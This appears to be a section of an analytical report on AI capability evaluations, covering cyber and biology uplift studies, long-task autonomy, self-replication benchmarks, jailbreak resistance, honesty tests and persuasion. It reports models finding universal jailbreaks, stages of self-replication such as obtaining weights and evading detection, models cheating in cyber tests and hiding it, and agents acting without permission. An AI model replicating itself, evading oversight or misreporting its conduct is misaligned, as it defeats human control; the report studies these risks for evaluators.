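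A simple total would give the database flaw the same weight as a harmless error in a program with few users. It also would not show that GPT-6 Astra exploited flaws as well as finding them. Comparing the two models' totals would also be risky because Irregular identifies flaws that GPT-6 Astra found and its predecessor did not, which doesn't show how many each model found altogether. A fair comparison would give both models the same targets and budget, then list the flaws that each found alone and those that both found.

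Irregular also compared the cost of successful runs, assuming the same price per token for both models, and found that GPT-6 Astra's were substantially cheaper. Comparing costs is useful because a model can find more flaws by searching for longer. Reporting the number of confirmed new flaws per thousand dollars, along with the total spent, would show these differences. As with cost per success, the calculation should include spending on unsuccessful runs.

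The company is reporting the flaws to their maintainers and has withheld technical details because some of the flaws may still be present in systems in use. Outsiders therefore cannot yet check every finding. Once fixes are available, a later report can give each flaw's public identifier, severity and fix date. Until then, a monitoring report should list these flaws as confirmed by the tester but not yet public, separately from those that maintainers have acknowledged.

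Models can also discover new flaws during tests built around known ones. *AgentCyberRange* reports that models identified vulnerabilities outside the benchmark's planned tasks. Testers should count these separately from the benchmark score, because a model could find an important new flaw and still fail the task it was given. Combining the two would also make scores depend on how many accidental flaws the benchmark's software contained.

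## Comparing models with human experts on biological tasks

In a cyber range, testers can watch a model carry out an entire attack, but in biology a person usually has to do the physical work. According to NTI's *AIxBio horizon scan winter 2025 2026*, laboratory robots are not yet widespread, and even advanced laboratories typically need a human operator. Monitoring reports therefore mostly compare a model's written answers with those of human experts. A smaller number of studies give people access to a model and measure what they can then do, on paper or in a laboratory.

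### How testers make an expert baseline

An expert baseline is the score that qualified people get on the same tasks as the models. For its question sets, the AI Security Institute used people with PhDs in biology or chemistry, or equivalent professionals, giving the example of someone with at least four years in biosecurity policy. Such a person may know a great deal about dangerous research but little about why an experiment has failed. Including policy specialists could lower the baseline on practical questions and make the models look better.

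Human experts can score low even when "expert" is defined narrowly. The Virology Capabilities Test, from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, has 322 questions about practical laboratory work. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* quotes the test's creators, who found that expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own sub-areas.

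The marking rule helps explain that low figure, because a person must select every correct answer to get credit. Suppose each question has five statements, and an expert judges each one correctly 74% of the time. If the judgements are independent, the expert gets all five right on 0.74^5, or 22%, of the questions. A model that judges each statement correctly 88% of the time would score about 53%. A 14 percentage point difference on single statements would therefore more than double the score.

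The precision of the baseline depends on the number of experts. If ten experts average 38% and their scores have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, the standard error is 15/√10, or nearly five points. Reducing this error requires testing more experts, because further runs of the model don't affect it.

Testers also have to decide which questions each expert answers. Specialists are expensive, and SecureBio often gives each one only part of a test. In its April 2026 assessment, GPT-5.5 outscored every specialist on three tests and all but one on the fourth. That specialist had answered only two questions. Someone with an even chance on each question would get both right a quarter of the time, so the specialist's higher score is weak evidence of greater skill. Comparing the model with each expert only on the questions that expert answered removes differences in difficulty, but results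 from very short tests remain unreliable.

The time limit also affects the expert baseline. The AI Security Institute says a model can write a laboratory protocol (step-by-step instructions for an experiment) in seconds, while an expert would need several hours. An expert given only one hour would probably write a worse protocol, which would lower the baseline. Experts also do better with the books, software and search engines they normally use. Testers now have to make sure that those tools contain no AI, since many search engines show AI-written summaries. If experts use these summaries, the baseline measures people with AI help and the model's lead shrinks.

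Experts paid a flat fee have little reason to spend another half-hour on a difficult question, while a bonus for correct answers gives them one. Testers often spend weeks getting a model's best performance, so the comparison is uneven if the human baseline comes from tired or indifferent experts.

These choices vary so much that developers' results can't be compared directly. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* identifies differences in methods, baselines and reporting formats as an obstacle for regulators. For example, "above expert level" in two system cards may refer to different kinds of experts who were given different amounts of time.

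### The Institute's results on written tasks

The AI Security Institute's two private question sets cover experiment design, laboratory techniques, the output of computational tools and general knowledge. Experts scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. In 2022, models scored about 40% below the experts in biology. They first passed the experts at the start of 2024, and by 2025 the best model scored about 60% above them. Models improved more slowly in chemistry.

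Models first wrote feasible protocols in late 2024, where "feasible" means a score of at least 5 on the Institute's ten-point scale. The Institute then confirmed some protocols in a laboratory, but what this shows depends on how it selected them. If it tested only high-scoring protocols, their success would show that a high score is meaningful, but not that 5 is the right threshold. Checking the threshold would also require testing some protocols that scored just below 5.

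The Institute also tests the advice models give when an experiment goes wrong. A model first outperformed experts on the text questions in mid-2024, and by the time of the Trends Report every frontier model the Institute tested did so. Other questions include images of problems a beginner might meet, such as contamination or an instrument reading that is hard to interpret, and imitate the way a beginner would ask for help. Experts scored 42%, 48% and 64% on the three image tasks, and models first beat them in mid-2025.

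Models did worst at designing plasmids, which are circular pieces of DNA that biologists use in genetic engineering. The first step was to fetch DNA sequences from a database. In the easy version, the Institute gave the model the sequences' reference numbers. In the hard version, the model had to work out from a general description which sequences it needed and where to find them. By 2025, models could do both, but they still struggled to produce a complete design, for example because they joined the pieces in the wrong order.

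The Institute writes that AI help might cut plasmid design from weeks to days. That could be true for a specialist who can spot and fix a design with its parts in the wrong order, but a beginner might take the same design into the laboratory and lose several weeks.

### Reading "60% better than experts"

The Institute reports many of these results as relative scores. If experts score *e* and the model scores *m*, the relative score is

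*r* = *m* / *e* − 1

A model 60% above a baseline of 38% therefore scores 0.38 × 1.6, or about 61%, and one 90% above a baseline of 44% scores about 84%.

| Test | Experts' score | Best model's relative score | Model's score | Difference in points | Highest possible relative score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology questions | 38% | +60% | About 61% | 23 | +163% |
| Biology troubleshooting | 44% | Almost +90% | About 84% | 40 | +127% |

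"60% better than experts" describes the model's score relative to the experts' score, and the model still gets almost four in ten of the biology questions wrong. The phrase is easy to misread as a lead of 60 percentage points, which would put the model at 98%. It also doesn't mean that a model is 60% more useful than a biologist, because the test measures correct answers to deliberately hard questions and a biologist's job includes much that the test doesn't cover.

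The last column of the table shows another difficulty, which is that a higher baseline leaves less room for a model to score above it. A perfect score is 163% above a baseline of 38%, but only 56% above a baseline of 64%, the highest baseline in the image tests. A model that scored 90% on both tests would be 137% above the first baseline and 41% above the second. Readers who compared only the relative scores would think the model was much better at the first test.

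Small errors in the expert baseline also have large effects on relative scores. If the model scores 61% and the experts' true average is 33%, the model's score is 85% higher than theirs. If their true average is 43%, it is 42% higher. A standard error of five points would make both averages plausible. A chart of relative scores should therefore show the uncertainty in the experts' scores as well as the model's.

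Some testers use percentiles, which have different weaknesses. *AI and biological risk forecasting key capability thresholds* reports that AI outperformed 94% of expert virologists on questions in their sub-areas. With 20 experts, a percentile can move only in steps of five points, and it stops rising once a model beats all of them. SecureBio placed GPT-5.5 in the 100th percentile on the Virology Capabilities Test with a score of 52.0%, so a later model could answer far more questions correctly and still have the same percentile.

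The simplest solution is for reports to print the absolute scores of both the model and the experts beside any relative score, along with the number of experts and how widely their scores varied.

### Public benchmarks and newer models

Concordia AI uses public benchmarks including BioLP-Bench, which tests whether a model can find mistakes in laboratory protocols. LAB-Bench is a broader set of multiple-choice questions that test whether a model would make a useful research assistant. According to Epoch AI, its sections include designing protocols, working with biological sequences and interpreting figures.

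In Concordia AI's first report, which covers the third quarter of 2025, four models outperformed experts on BioLP-Bench, and two did so on the part of LAB-Bench about planning DNA assembly. On questions about DNA and protein sequences, the best model scored 71.5, about 9% below the experts' score of 79. Whether models outperformed experts therefore depended on the benchmark. These results fit the Institute's finding that models were better at giving advice on protocols than at working with sequences.

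Concordia AI's headline findings from 2026 include no new comparisons between models and human experts. In May, it reported that safeguards against misuse were improving, and the risk indices that rose in August combine capability with safety.

SecureBio gives a more direct view of 2026 through a public dashboard of all its model scores. The dashboard covers more than three years and nine companies, and SecureBio runs the models in identical configurations. Frontier models have passed its expert baselines and continue to improve. GPT-5.5 scored between 52% and 65% on SecureBio's four question-based tests in April, which leaves plenty of room for higher scores, although a perfect score may be impossible if a few questions have disputed answers.

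Refusals complicate these comparisons because testers can either count refused questions as wrong or leave them out. Leaving them out gives a fairer idea of what the model knows, unless the refused questions were also the hardest. Claude Opus 4 scored higher than GPT-5.5 on a molecular biology test, but only on the questions it answered, and it refused more than half. To avoid this problem with a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, SecureBio tested a version without biological safeguards. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found that the model remained highly capable, with mixed changes from earlier models and no distinct jump in biological ability.

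A flat result can also be a sign of saturation. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, a study from the research organisation RAND, addressed this with item response theory, a method from educational testing. In a common version, the chance that a model answers a question correctly is

*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(θ − *b*)))

Here θ is the model's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply the question separates weaker models from stronger ones. The information a question gives about ability is proportional to *P*(1 − *P*), which is greatest when the model has a 50% chance of answering correctly. At a 95% chance, the question gives only about a fifth as much.

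Ellison and colleagues found that many biology tasks no longer distinguished between models, but a set of harder ones still did. Recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks thought to be relevant to real-world risk. An average over the whole benchmark would hide these gains, because models have almost no room to improve on the easy questions. Producers could report the hard questions separately and replace the ones that every recent model answers correctly.

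### Uplift studies on paper

A model can beat experts without making an untrained person much more capable, because the person still has to ask the right questions, recognise mistakes and follow the advice. Uplift studies measure what the person and the model achieve together.

The AI Security Institute asked people without scientific expertise to write protocols for a task in virology. Those who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol of those who had only the internet, with a confidence interval of 2.8 to 7.9. The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. If *p*₀ is the success rate without AI and *OR* is the odds ratio, the success rate with AI is

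*p*₁ = *OR* × *p*₀ / (1 − *p*₀ + *OR* × *p*₀)

If 20% of people succeed without AI, their odds of success are 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. Multiplying by 4.7 gives odds of 1.175, which corresponds to a success rate of 54%. People with AI would therefore be 2.7 times as likely to succeed, not 4.7 times as a casual reader might assume. The Institute did not publish the success rate without AI beside the odds ratio, and the table shows how much the result depends on that rate.

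| Assumed success rate without AI | Rate with AI | Range from the confidence interval | How many times as likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20% | 13% to 29% | 4.0 |
| 20% | 54% | 41% to 66% | 2.7 |
| 50% | 82% | 74% to 89% | 1.6 |

Even the lower end of the interval is a substantial effect, so the study is good evidence that models help untrained people write better protocols. Writing a feasible protocol does not show that a person could carry it out.

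*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested a wider range of computer-based work across eight benchmarks. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months. Another 47 people with scientific or technical backgrounds and programming experience did longer coding and agent tasks, usually one each. Novices with models were about four times as accurate as those without. They beat the expert baseline on three of the four benchmarks that had one, but did worse than the models did on their own.

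That last result suggests that novices sometimes rejected good answers or asked poor questions. It also means that a model's own score can overstate how well a person using it will do. The written part of the study included only ten people, so their particular habits with AI could have had a large effect on the result, however many questions they answered.

### Novices in the laboratory

The AI Security Institute reports that, in its internal studies, novices with access to a model succeeded at hard laboratory tasks, and those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. To know how much the model helped, readers would also need the success rate of a similar group without one. The link between heavier use and success is weak evidence that the model helped, since keen or well-organised participants may both ask more questions and do better laboratory work.

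In a 2025 pilot, Romero-Severson and colleagues compared two groups, but with only ten novices. They found no significant difference, but a trial that small could easily miss a real effect, and there were some signs that the models helped.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial, which took place between June and August 2025 at Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. Both groups could use the internet, and one also had the latest models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the filters that block dangerous answers switched off. Everyone received four hours of training in using AI before the assignment.

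Over eight weeks, the participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They worked alone on five tasks that together simulated the work of producing a virus, using harmless materials. The organisers gave them goals and safety training but no instructions for the experiments. Participants had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

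The main measure, chosen in advance, was whether participants completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Almost nobody in either group completed all three.

| Outcome | With models | Internet only | One-sided *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 0.759 |
| Grew cells successfully, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | 0.059 |
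| Grew cells successfully, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% | 0.025 |

The *p*-value is the chance of a result at least this favourable to the models if they had no effect. By the usual standard of 0.05, the models made no detectable difference to the main outcome. The cell-growing results favour the models more, but the only significant one excludes people who dropped out or missed sessions. It is also one of several comparisons, which makes its low *p*-value less convincing.

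Other measures suggest a modest benefit. The group with models grew cells successfully about six days earlier, and more of its members reached 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues combined the tasks in a statistical model after the trial and estimated that AI made success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely. The 95% credible interval, the range that contains the true value with 95% probability under their statistical model, ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so it included both a small harm and a large benefit.

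The trial was less informative than its size suggests because so few people succeeded. The researchers had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. At the observed rates, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. To detect a rise from 6.6% to 13.2% with 80% power, a conventional two-sided test would need about 320 people in each group, roughly four times as many as took part.

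The result makes an effect as large as the one in the AI Security Institute's written study unlikely. With a 6.6% success rate in the internet group, an odds ratio of 4.7 would have raised the rate in the other group to about 25%, or 19 people, but four succeeded. The two studies used different tasks, models and participants, but the comparison shows why a monitoring report should not assume that an odds ratio from a written study applies to laboratory work.

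#### Why the models helped so little

One explanation is tacit knowledge, the skill and judgement that people acquire through practice and find hard to put into words. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource, ahead of any single model, perhaps because they could watch someone do the work. Two-fifths of the novices with access to models also never uploaded an image, so they never tried the kind of visual troubleshooting in which the Institute had found that models beat experts.

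Hong and colleagues found no significant link between how much participants used the models and whether they grew cells successfully, whereas the Institute did find one in its internal studies. Over the eight weeks, participants with models became less convinced that AI was helping them, while those without models became more convinced that it would have helped.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) gives another explanation, based on the participants' conversations and notebooks. The reanalysis, a joint project of SecureBio and RAND, focused on the DNA task. Before starting the lab work, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA and the right way to join them, which they could do entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 people who requested materials as having chosen correctly, but many of them had requested several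 pieces and then used the wrong ones.

Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 of the 56 people made a final attempt that could have worked, and 12 of those 29 succeeded. The success rate for the laboratory part was therefore about 41%. Assuming that all 56 had started with a workable plan would put it at 21%. The models had frequently given wrong advice, which explains part of what looked like a lack of manual skill.

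The 41% figure may be too high for novices in general, because the people who chose correctly were probably more careful or more capable than the rest. But the reanalysis weakens the claim that the trial measured a barrier AI cannot lower. The Institute's plasmid test had already shown that models in 2025 could retrieve sequences but then put them together wrongly, so a written test predicted one of the problems in the laboratory.

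According to Rodriguez and colleagues, models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better. A new trial might therefore find a larger effect. The Active Site result describes mid-2025 models, and a report that cites it should give that date. Hong and colleagues themselves warn against using their result to estimate the worst case at the frontier.

### Tests closer to laboratory work

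Some newer tests try to reflect real laboratory work more closely without the expense of a laboratory trial. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces a benchmark of 100 routine tasks in which agents interpret raw experimental data. OpenAI says older benchmarks often use charts and images selected for scientific papers, whereas everyday laboratory work includes failed experiments and conflicting observations.

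*Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes several more tests. In one, the model predicts which hypotheses an experiment will support. The test uses 21 unpublished results from seven academics. This protects well against contamination, but 21 results are too few to measure small improvements. Another test, by Sequitur Research, measured how much of a simulated laboratory workflow GPT-6.2 Astra could carry out on its own. A simulation can show whether the model plans the steps sensibly, but it may omit the accidents and faulty equipment of a real laboratory.

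Other tests examine whether agents can use specialised biological software, such as programs that predict the shapes of proteins. Lee, Worland and colleagues found in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (2026) that agents could manage initial interactions with such tools, which might lower the expertise people need. They recommended targeted tests of whether agents can produce designs. In October, AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) described a test of whether agents can recreate tools whose developers have published only partial information. If they can, withholding a tool gives less protection than its developer might expect.

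Testers' design choices matter more in these agent tests. RAND's 2026 paper *Measuring Biological Capabilities and Risks of AI Agents* calls the tests promising but sensitive to interpretation, because what a result means depends on choices that testers often leave implicit or document poorly.

### Does a higher score mean a greater danger?

*Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) uses examples of models' advice to argue that current systems can already guide motivated users towards biological weapons. It calls for benchmarks that break the work into its key elements, so that testers can see where a model's guidance is good enough. The examples are evidence about the advice a user can get. The Active Site trial tested whether novices could act on advice, and most could not do so well enough to finish.

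Turner (2026), in *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*, discusses the gap between what biosecurity tests measure and an estimate of actual risk. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) treats capability as only one part of risk, alongside how easily people can access a system and how serious the consequences could be. The user's expertise and ability to turn an answer into physical work also matter. On this view, a model could move from 60% to 90% above the experts without changing the risk much, if something else holds back the people who might misuse it.

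Much of the disagreement concerns how hard that "something else" is to overcome. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) object to treating all laboratory skill as a single obstacle, and instead rank skills by how long they take to learn. Simple manual techniques take days with supervision or weeks without it, following a protocol reliably takes weeks to months, and diagnosing an undocumented failure takes years. They argue that the simplest route to harm needs only the basic skills, which large numbers of students and amateurs have acquired.

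Many of those students had teachers to correct them, which a person working in secret would lack. The Active Site trial is a better test because its participants had no teacher, and its results partly support both sides. More than half of the people with only the internet learned to grow cells, which had been expected to be difficult, but fewer than one in ten finished the core sequence. Basic manual skill therefore looks like a weak barrier. Combining several skills remained a strong barrier for novices with about 156 hours in the laboratory, though someone more determined could spend much longer.

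Trained biologists may have more to gain from AI than novices, because they can spot wrong answers and already have the manual skills. In a written trial described in Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, biologists with PhDs scored 0.64 on average with a model and 0.37 with only the internet, although none of their plans was fully workable. SecureBio judged that the high-level answers GPT-5.5 did not refuse to give would probably do little for novices but might help experienced people plan their research. Public laboratory trials have concentrated on novices, so they have largely not tested how much AI helps experts.

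Obtaining materials is a separate obstacle. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory, equipment and ingredients, so they did not test whether participants could have obtained them. Better answers from a model do not make a supplier more willing to sell to a stranger. The obstacle is smaller for people who already work in a laboratory and can order supplies without attracting attention, and these people are also best able to use a model's advice.

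Intent is the hardest factor for a monitoring report to measure. Few people want to cause mass harm, so we can expect few attempts, but AI could still increase the risk. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 people had this intention, 5% of them could obtain the materials, and 2% of those had the skill. One person would then have the intent, materials and skill. If AI raised the share with the skill to 6%, three people would. If only 100 people had the intention, the average would rise from 0.1 to 0.3 people, so the risk would still triple.

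A test score is relevant to only the last of those three figures, and even then a laboratory trial is needed to connect the score with what people can do. SecureBio's *2025 in Review* listed understanding that connection better among its aims for 2026. The most useful next study would repeat the Active Site trial with current models and enough participants to detect a moderate effect, including people who already have some laboratory training.

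## Measuring autonomy, safeguards and influence on people

Cyber and biology tests mainly measure what someone could do with a model's help. Monitoring reports also cover harm that can happen without a malicious user, for example when an agent acts outside its instructions or a person comes to depend on a chatbot. They therefore include tests of how long models can work alone, whether they could copy themselves to other computers, how honest they are and how they affect users. The reports also include tests of safeguards, which determine how much of a model's ability a malicious user can access.

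### Long software tasks

An agent that can work for hours without direction can do more useful work than one that needs constant help, but it can also do more damage before anyone checks on it. In the Trends Report, the AI Security Institute measured this autonomy with well-specified software tasks, sorted by how long experts estimated a person would need. The best models' success rate on tasks that would take a person at least an hour rose from less than 5% in late 2023 to more than 40% by mid-2025.

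The category has no upper limit, so the score depends on how many tasks of each length the testers include. A model that completes most 90-minute tasks but no ten-hour ones could score well or badly. The times are also experts' estimates, and people may be faster or slower in practice.

Hour-long tasks are now too short to separate the leading models. In March 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.6 could complete software tasks of about 12 hours half the time. The 95% confidence interval was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR's test suite contained few very long tasks and the model had nearly saturated it. METR has since added much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

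METR's November update also included more open-ended work. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, describe these capabilities as increasingly hard to measure. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). One likely reason is that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results, works best where software can check the answer. Software can also check well-specified programming tasks, so results on them probably overstate how well models would do at work in which someone first has to decide what to do.

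Data on how AI companies use their own models also suggest that benchmarks overstate the length of tasks models can complete. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared task lengths estimated from benchmark scores with internal data from OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam derived the benchmark estimates from a general capability index, so some of the gap may come from the conversion. Even a much smaller gap would be a reason not to assume that a model with a week-long time horizon can replace an employee for a week.

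### Self-replication

A model that could copy itself onto other computers and keep running there would be hard to shut down. The Institute tracks this ability with RepliBench, a benchmark that divides self-replication into obtaining the model's own weights (its trained parameters), obtaining computing power, installing a copy and keeping that copy running. Tasks include passing a financial company's identity checks and buying computing power from a cloud provider. On the 11 tasks in the Trends Report, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

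An average success rate can hide a stage at which models nearly always fail. The Institute found that models were best at obtaining computing power and money, and struggled to install copies and keep them running. Suppose a model succeeds at four stages 90%, 90%, 40% and 20% of the time. Its average is 60%, but it completes all four only about 6% of the time if the stages are independent and it gets one try at each.

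The simplifications add to the uncertainty. A simulated bank has only the checks that the testers built, and a real one may also have fraud investigators who notice a strange account a week later. A model replicating itself in the real world would also have to avoid detection throughout. Failure on a simplified task is more informative than success, because a model that can't do the easy version is unlikely to manage the real one. The Institute judged in 2025 that models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions.

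By October 2026, some models could self-replicate from beginning to end in simplified tests. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) describes experiments at Anthropic in which GLM-5.2 and stronger models did this. Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them. One with 9 billion parameters got a model running on eight of nine types of hardware. The study concerned cheap connected devices such as Android TV boxes, which matter because no data centre operator could switch them all off.

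These tests were simplified too. Deccan Chronicle's *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) notes that Anthropic had removed some security steps. Zhou and Freeman also extrapolate that small models will match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate. They expect such a replicator to spread slowly, taking days to double. If it doubled every three days, one copy would still become about 1,000 in a month.

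GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model, so it would only have to download its parameters to complete the first stage of RepliBench. A closed model would have to steal its parameters from its developer. Reports should therefore show results for open and closed models separately.

Shanghai AI Laboratory sets a more demanding criterion for success. Its *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) defines self-replication as deploying a complete, working replica on another machine without human supervision. The latest version adds a scenario in which the model faces repeated threats of termination. This tests whether pressure makes a model more likely to copy itself, which RepliBench does not test.

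The Institute's definition covers models that copy themselves without an explicit instruction, but its tests give the model the task, so they measure whether a model can replicate and provide little evidence about whether it would. According to the UK government's December 2025 press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, no model in the Institute's tests had shown harmful or spontaneous behaviour. In August 2026, the Institute reported the 10 test runs in which agents had acted against real people and organisations without permission. Attacking a software project is different from self-replication, but after that incident evaluators can no longer assume that models will use dangerous abilities only when told to. METR's finding that companies' internal agents could plausibly start a small unauthorised operation is another reason to test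 inclination as well as ability.

### Safeguards

The refusal rate, the share of harmful prompts that a model declines to answer, is the easier of the two common safeguard measures to run. It depends heavily on the prompts. In Concordia AI's first report, 40% of models refused more than four-fifths of the prompts in one set of harmful biology questions, but only 15% did in another. Testers also need to include harmless questions, because a model that refused everything would have a perfect refusal rate but couldn't help with legitimate requests, such as a biology student's questions.

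A fixed list of prompts can't represent an attacker who keeps rephrasing a request, as Concordia AI's DeepSeek assessment showed. The Institute instead measures how long its specialists need to find a universal jailbreak, a way around the safeguards that works for many harmful requests. A jailbreak counts only if the answers it produces are nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards.

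The Trends Report compares two leading models released six months apart, in 2024 and 2025. Specialists took 10 minutes to defeat one model's protections against biological misuse and more than seven hours to defeat the other's, about 40 times as long. However, they spent the 10 minutes finding and applying a weakness that was already public, so that figure excludes the work of discovering it. For the other model, they had to develop a new jailbreak. The total effort behind the two attacks may therefore differ by much less than a factor of 40.

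The comparison shows that strong safeguards can make an attack take more effort, but two models can't establish a trend. AISI found universal jailbreaks for every system it tested. Some other recent models were vulnerable even to basic, widely available jailbreaks, and biological misuse is among the best-defended categories. A report should therefore give a range of times across developers and types of request, along with the specialists' experience. Reports may also need to include computing cost alongside hours from now on, because in February 2026 AISI introduced an automated technique that finds universal jailbreaks in the best-defended systems.

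More capable models are not reliably better at resisting attacks. The Institute compared models' scores on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, with the success rate of attacks from a public contest. In a linear fit, GPQA scores accounted for less than 10% of the variation in robustness (*R*² = 0.097). The Institute attributes robustness mostly to how much effort companies put into defences. The data fit that explanation, but the comparison mixes developers with different budgets and priorities, so capability might still improve robustness among one company's models.

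Safeguards can be worth having even if they eventually fail. Building a model with a given ability gets cheaper over time, so a dangerous ability that only a few companies can produce today will later be within many people's reach. Strong safeguards on the first models give governments and companies time to prepare, which the Institute calls an adaptation buffer. The number of hours experts need to break the safeguards helps to show how strong they are, but the length of the buffer also depends on how quickly open-weight models catch up.

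### Honesty and loss of control

Honesty is one of the few behaviours related to loss of control that testers can measure with an ordinary benchmark. *A benchmark for measuring honesty in AI systems* introduces MASK, a set of more than 1,000 scenarios developed with the company Scale AI. To separate honesty from accuracy, testers first ask a question neutrally to establish the model's "belief", meaning the answer it gives when nothing in the prompt favours another. They then create a situation that encourages a false answer and check whether the model contradicts that belief.

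A model that always gives Sydney as the capital of Australia is wrong but honest by this definition. A model that gives Canberra when asked neutrally but Sydney under pressure is dishonest, even though its neutral answer is correct. The distinction matters because larger models tend to have more factual knowledge, which can make them look more truthful. The MASK paper found that larger models were not necessarily more honest. In Concordia AI's first report, only four models scored above 80 out of 100 on MASK, and 30% scored below 50.

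Concordia AI treats dishonesty as an early warning of loss of control, because a dishonest model may misrepresent its abilities or actions. This is relevant because people who supervise agents rely partly on what the agents report. But a model can lie in a test because the prompt gave it a role that called for lying, and a weak model that lies often may be unable to escape control. A model could also report its actions accurately and still do something its operator had forbidden.

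Tests of agents at work come closer to the actual concern. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most of the models that cheated in AISI's cyber tests did not admit it when asked. Those models were concealing their own conduct from an overseer, whereas a model in MASK may only be contradicting a fact about the world.

A MASK score may also stop being accurate after further training. Liu and colleagues found that contaminating only 1% to 5% of the training data could make models dishonest in unrelated areas. MASK is therefore a fair measure of how far to trust a particular model version's statements under pressure, but a poor measure of loss-of-control risk as a whole.

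This affects how to read Concordia AI's report for the first quarter of 2026, which found that safeguards against misuse had improved while loss-of-control safety had stagnated. One plausible explanation is that developers can add filters that block requests about weapons, but have no comparable filter for a model that misreports its own work. If the loss-of-control score still relies largely on honesty tests, though, the result shows only that models have not become more honest, and they may have become easier to control in other ways.

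### Persuasion and emotional use

The Institute measures persuasion by recording people's views on political issues before and after they talk to a model, and comparing the change with a control group's. If support for a policy rose by 12 percentage points among people who talked to the model and by 2 points in the control group, the effect would be 10 points. The journal *Science* published the research in December 2025.

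Larger models were more persuasive. To isolate the effect of size, the Institute gave open models of different sizes the same further training. Training models specifically to persuade had a greater effect than size and let small open models rival larger, more expensive ones, so a report that tracks only the largest commercial models could miss some of the most persuasive systems.

The Institute also writes that the methods that make models more persuasive tend to make them less accurate. The most persuasive prompt, an instruction to fill the conversation with factual claims, substantially reduced accuracy. The evidence on model size is less consistent. Accuracy rose with size among the open models that the Institute trained in the same way, but results for developers' own models varied widely.

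AI may affect people who are looking for information differently from people in a conversation designed to change their minds. In a survey of nearly 2,500 British voters, 32% of chatbot users had used AI to research election topics in the week before the 2024 general election, equivalent to 13% of eligible voters. In a separate experiment, using AI increased belief in accurate information and reduced belief in misinformation by almost as much as ordinary internet searches did. The Institute notes that other studies have reached different conclusions about misinformation.

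Shanghai AI Laboratory tests whether models can change other models' opinions. This kind of test costs much less than recruiting people, so a team can repeat it for every release, but it doesn't measure how much a model would persuade people. Teams that produce monitoring reports could use it to choose which models to test with human participants.

The Institute studied emotional use through surveys, randomised trials and an analysis of online discussions. In a survey of 2,028 people chosen to match the British population, 33% had used AI for companionship, emotional support or social interaction in the previous year. Eight per cent did so weekly and 4% daily. The executive summary gives the yearly figure as "over a third", but 33% is just under a third, and sampling error alone gives a range of about 31% to 35%. The yearly figure includes people who tried a companion app only once, so the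 weekly and daily figures are better evidence of how many people might become dependent.

To look for signs of dependence, the Institute studied an online forum for users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with AI characters. During one outage, posts per hour rose to more than 30 times the average, and many users described anxiety, restlessness or disrupted sleep. This is good evidence that some people are strongly attached to the service, but it can't show how many, since people upset by an outage are the most likely to post about it.

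One reason to include such work in a capability report is that a model's effects depend on how people use it as well as what it can do. A modest ability to persuade matters more when millions of voters consult chatbots. A government body is also well placed to run national surveys, which developers have less reason to publish. The Institute applied the same reasoning to agents in finance, classifying more than 1,000 public tools that connect AI systems to financial services. It found that new tools increasingly let agents carry out transactions as well as read data. The study counted published tools but did not measure how often they were used.

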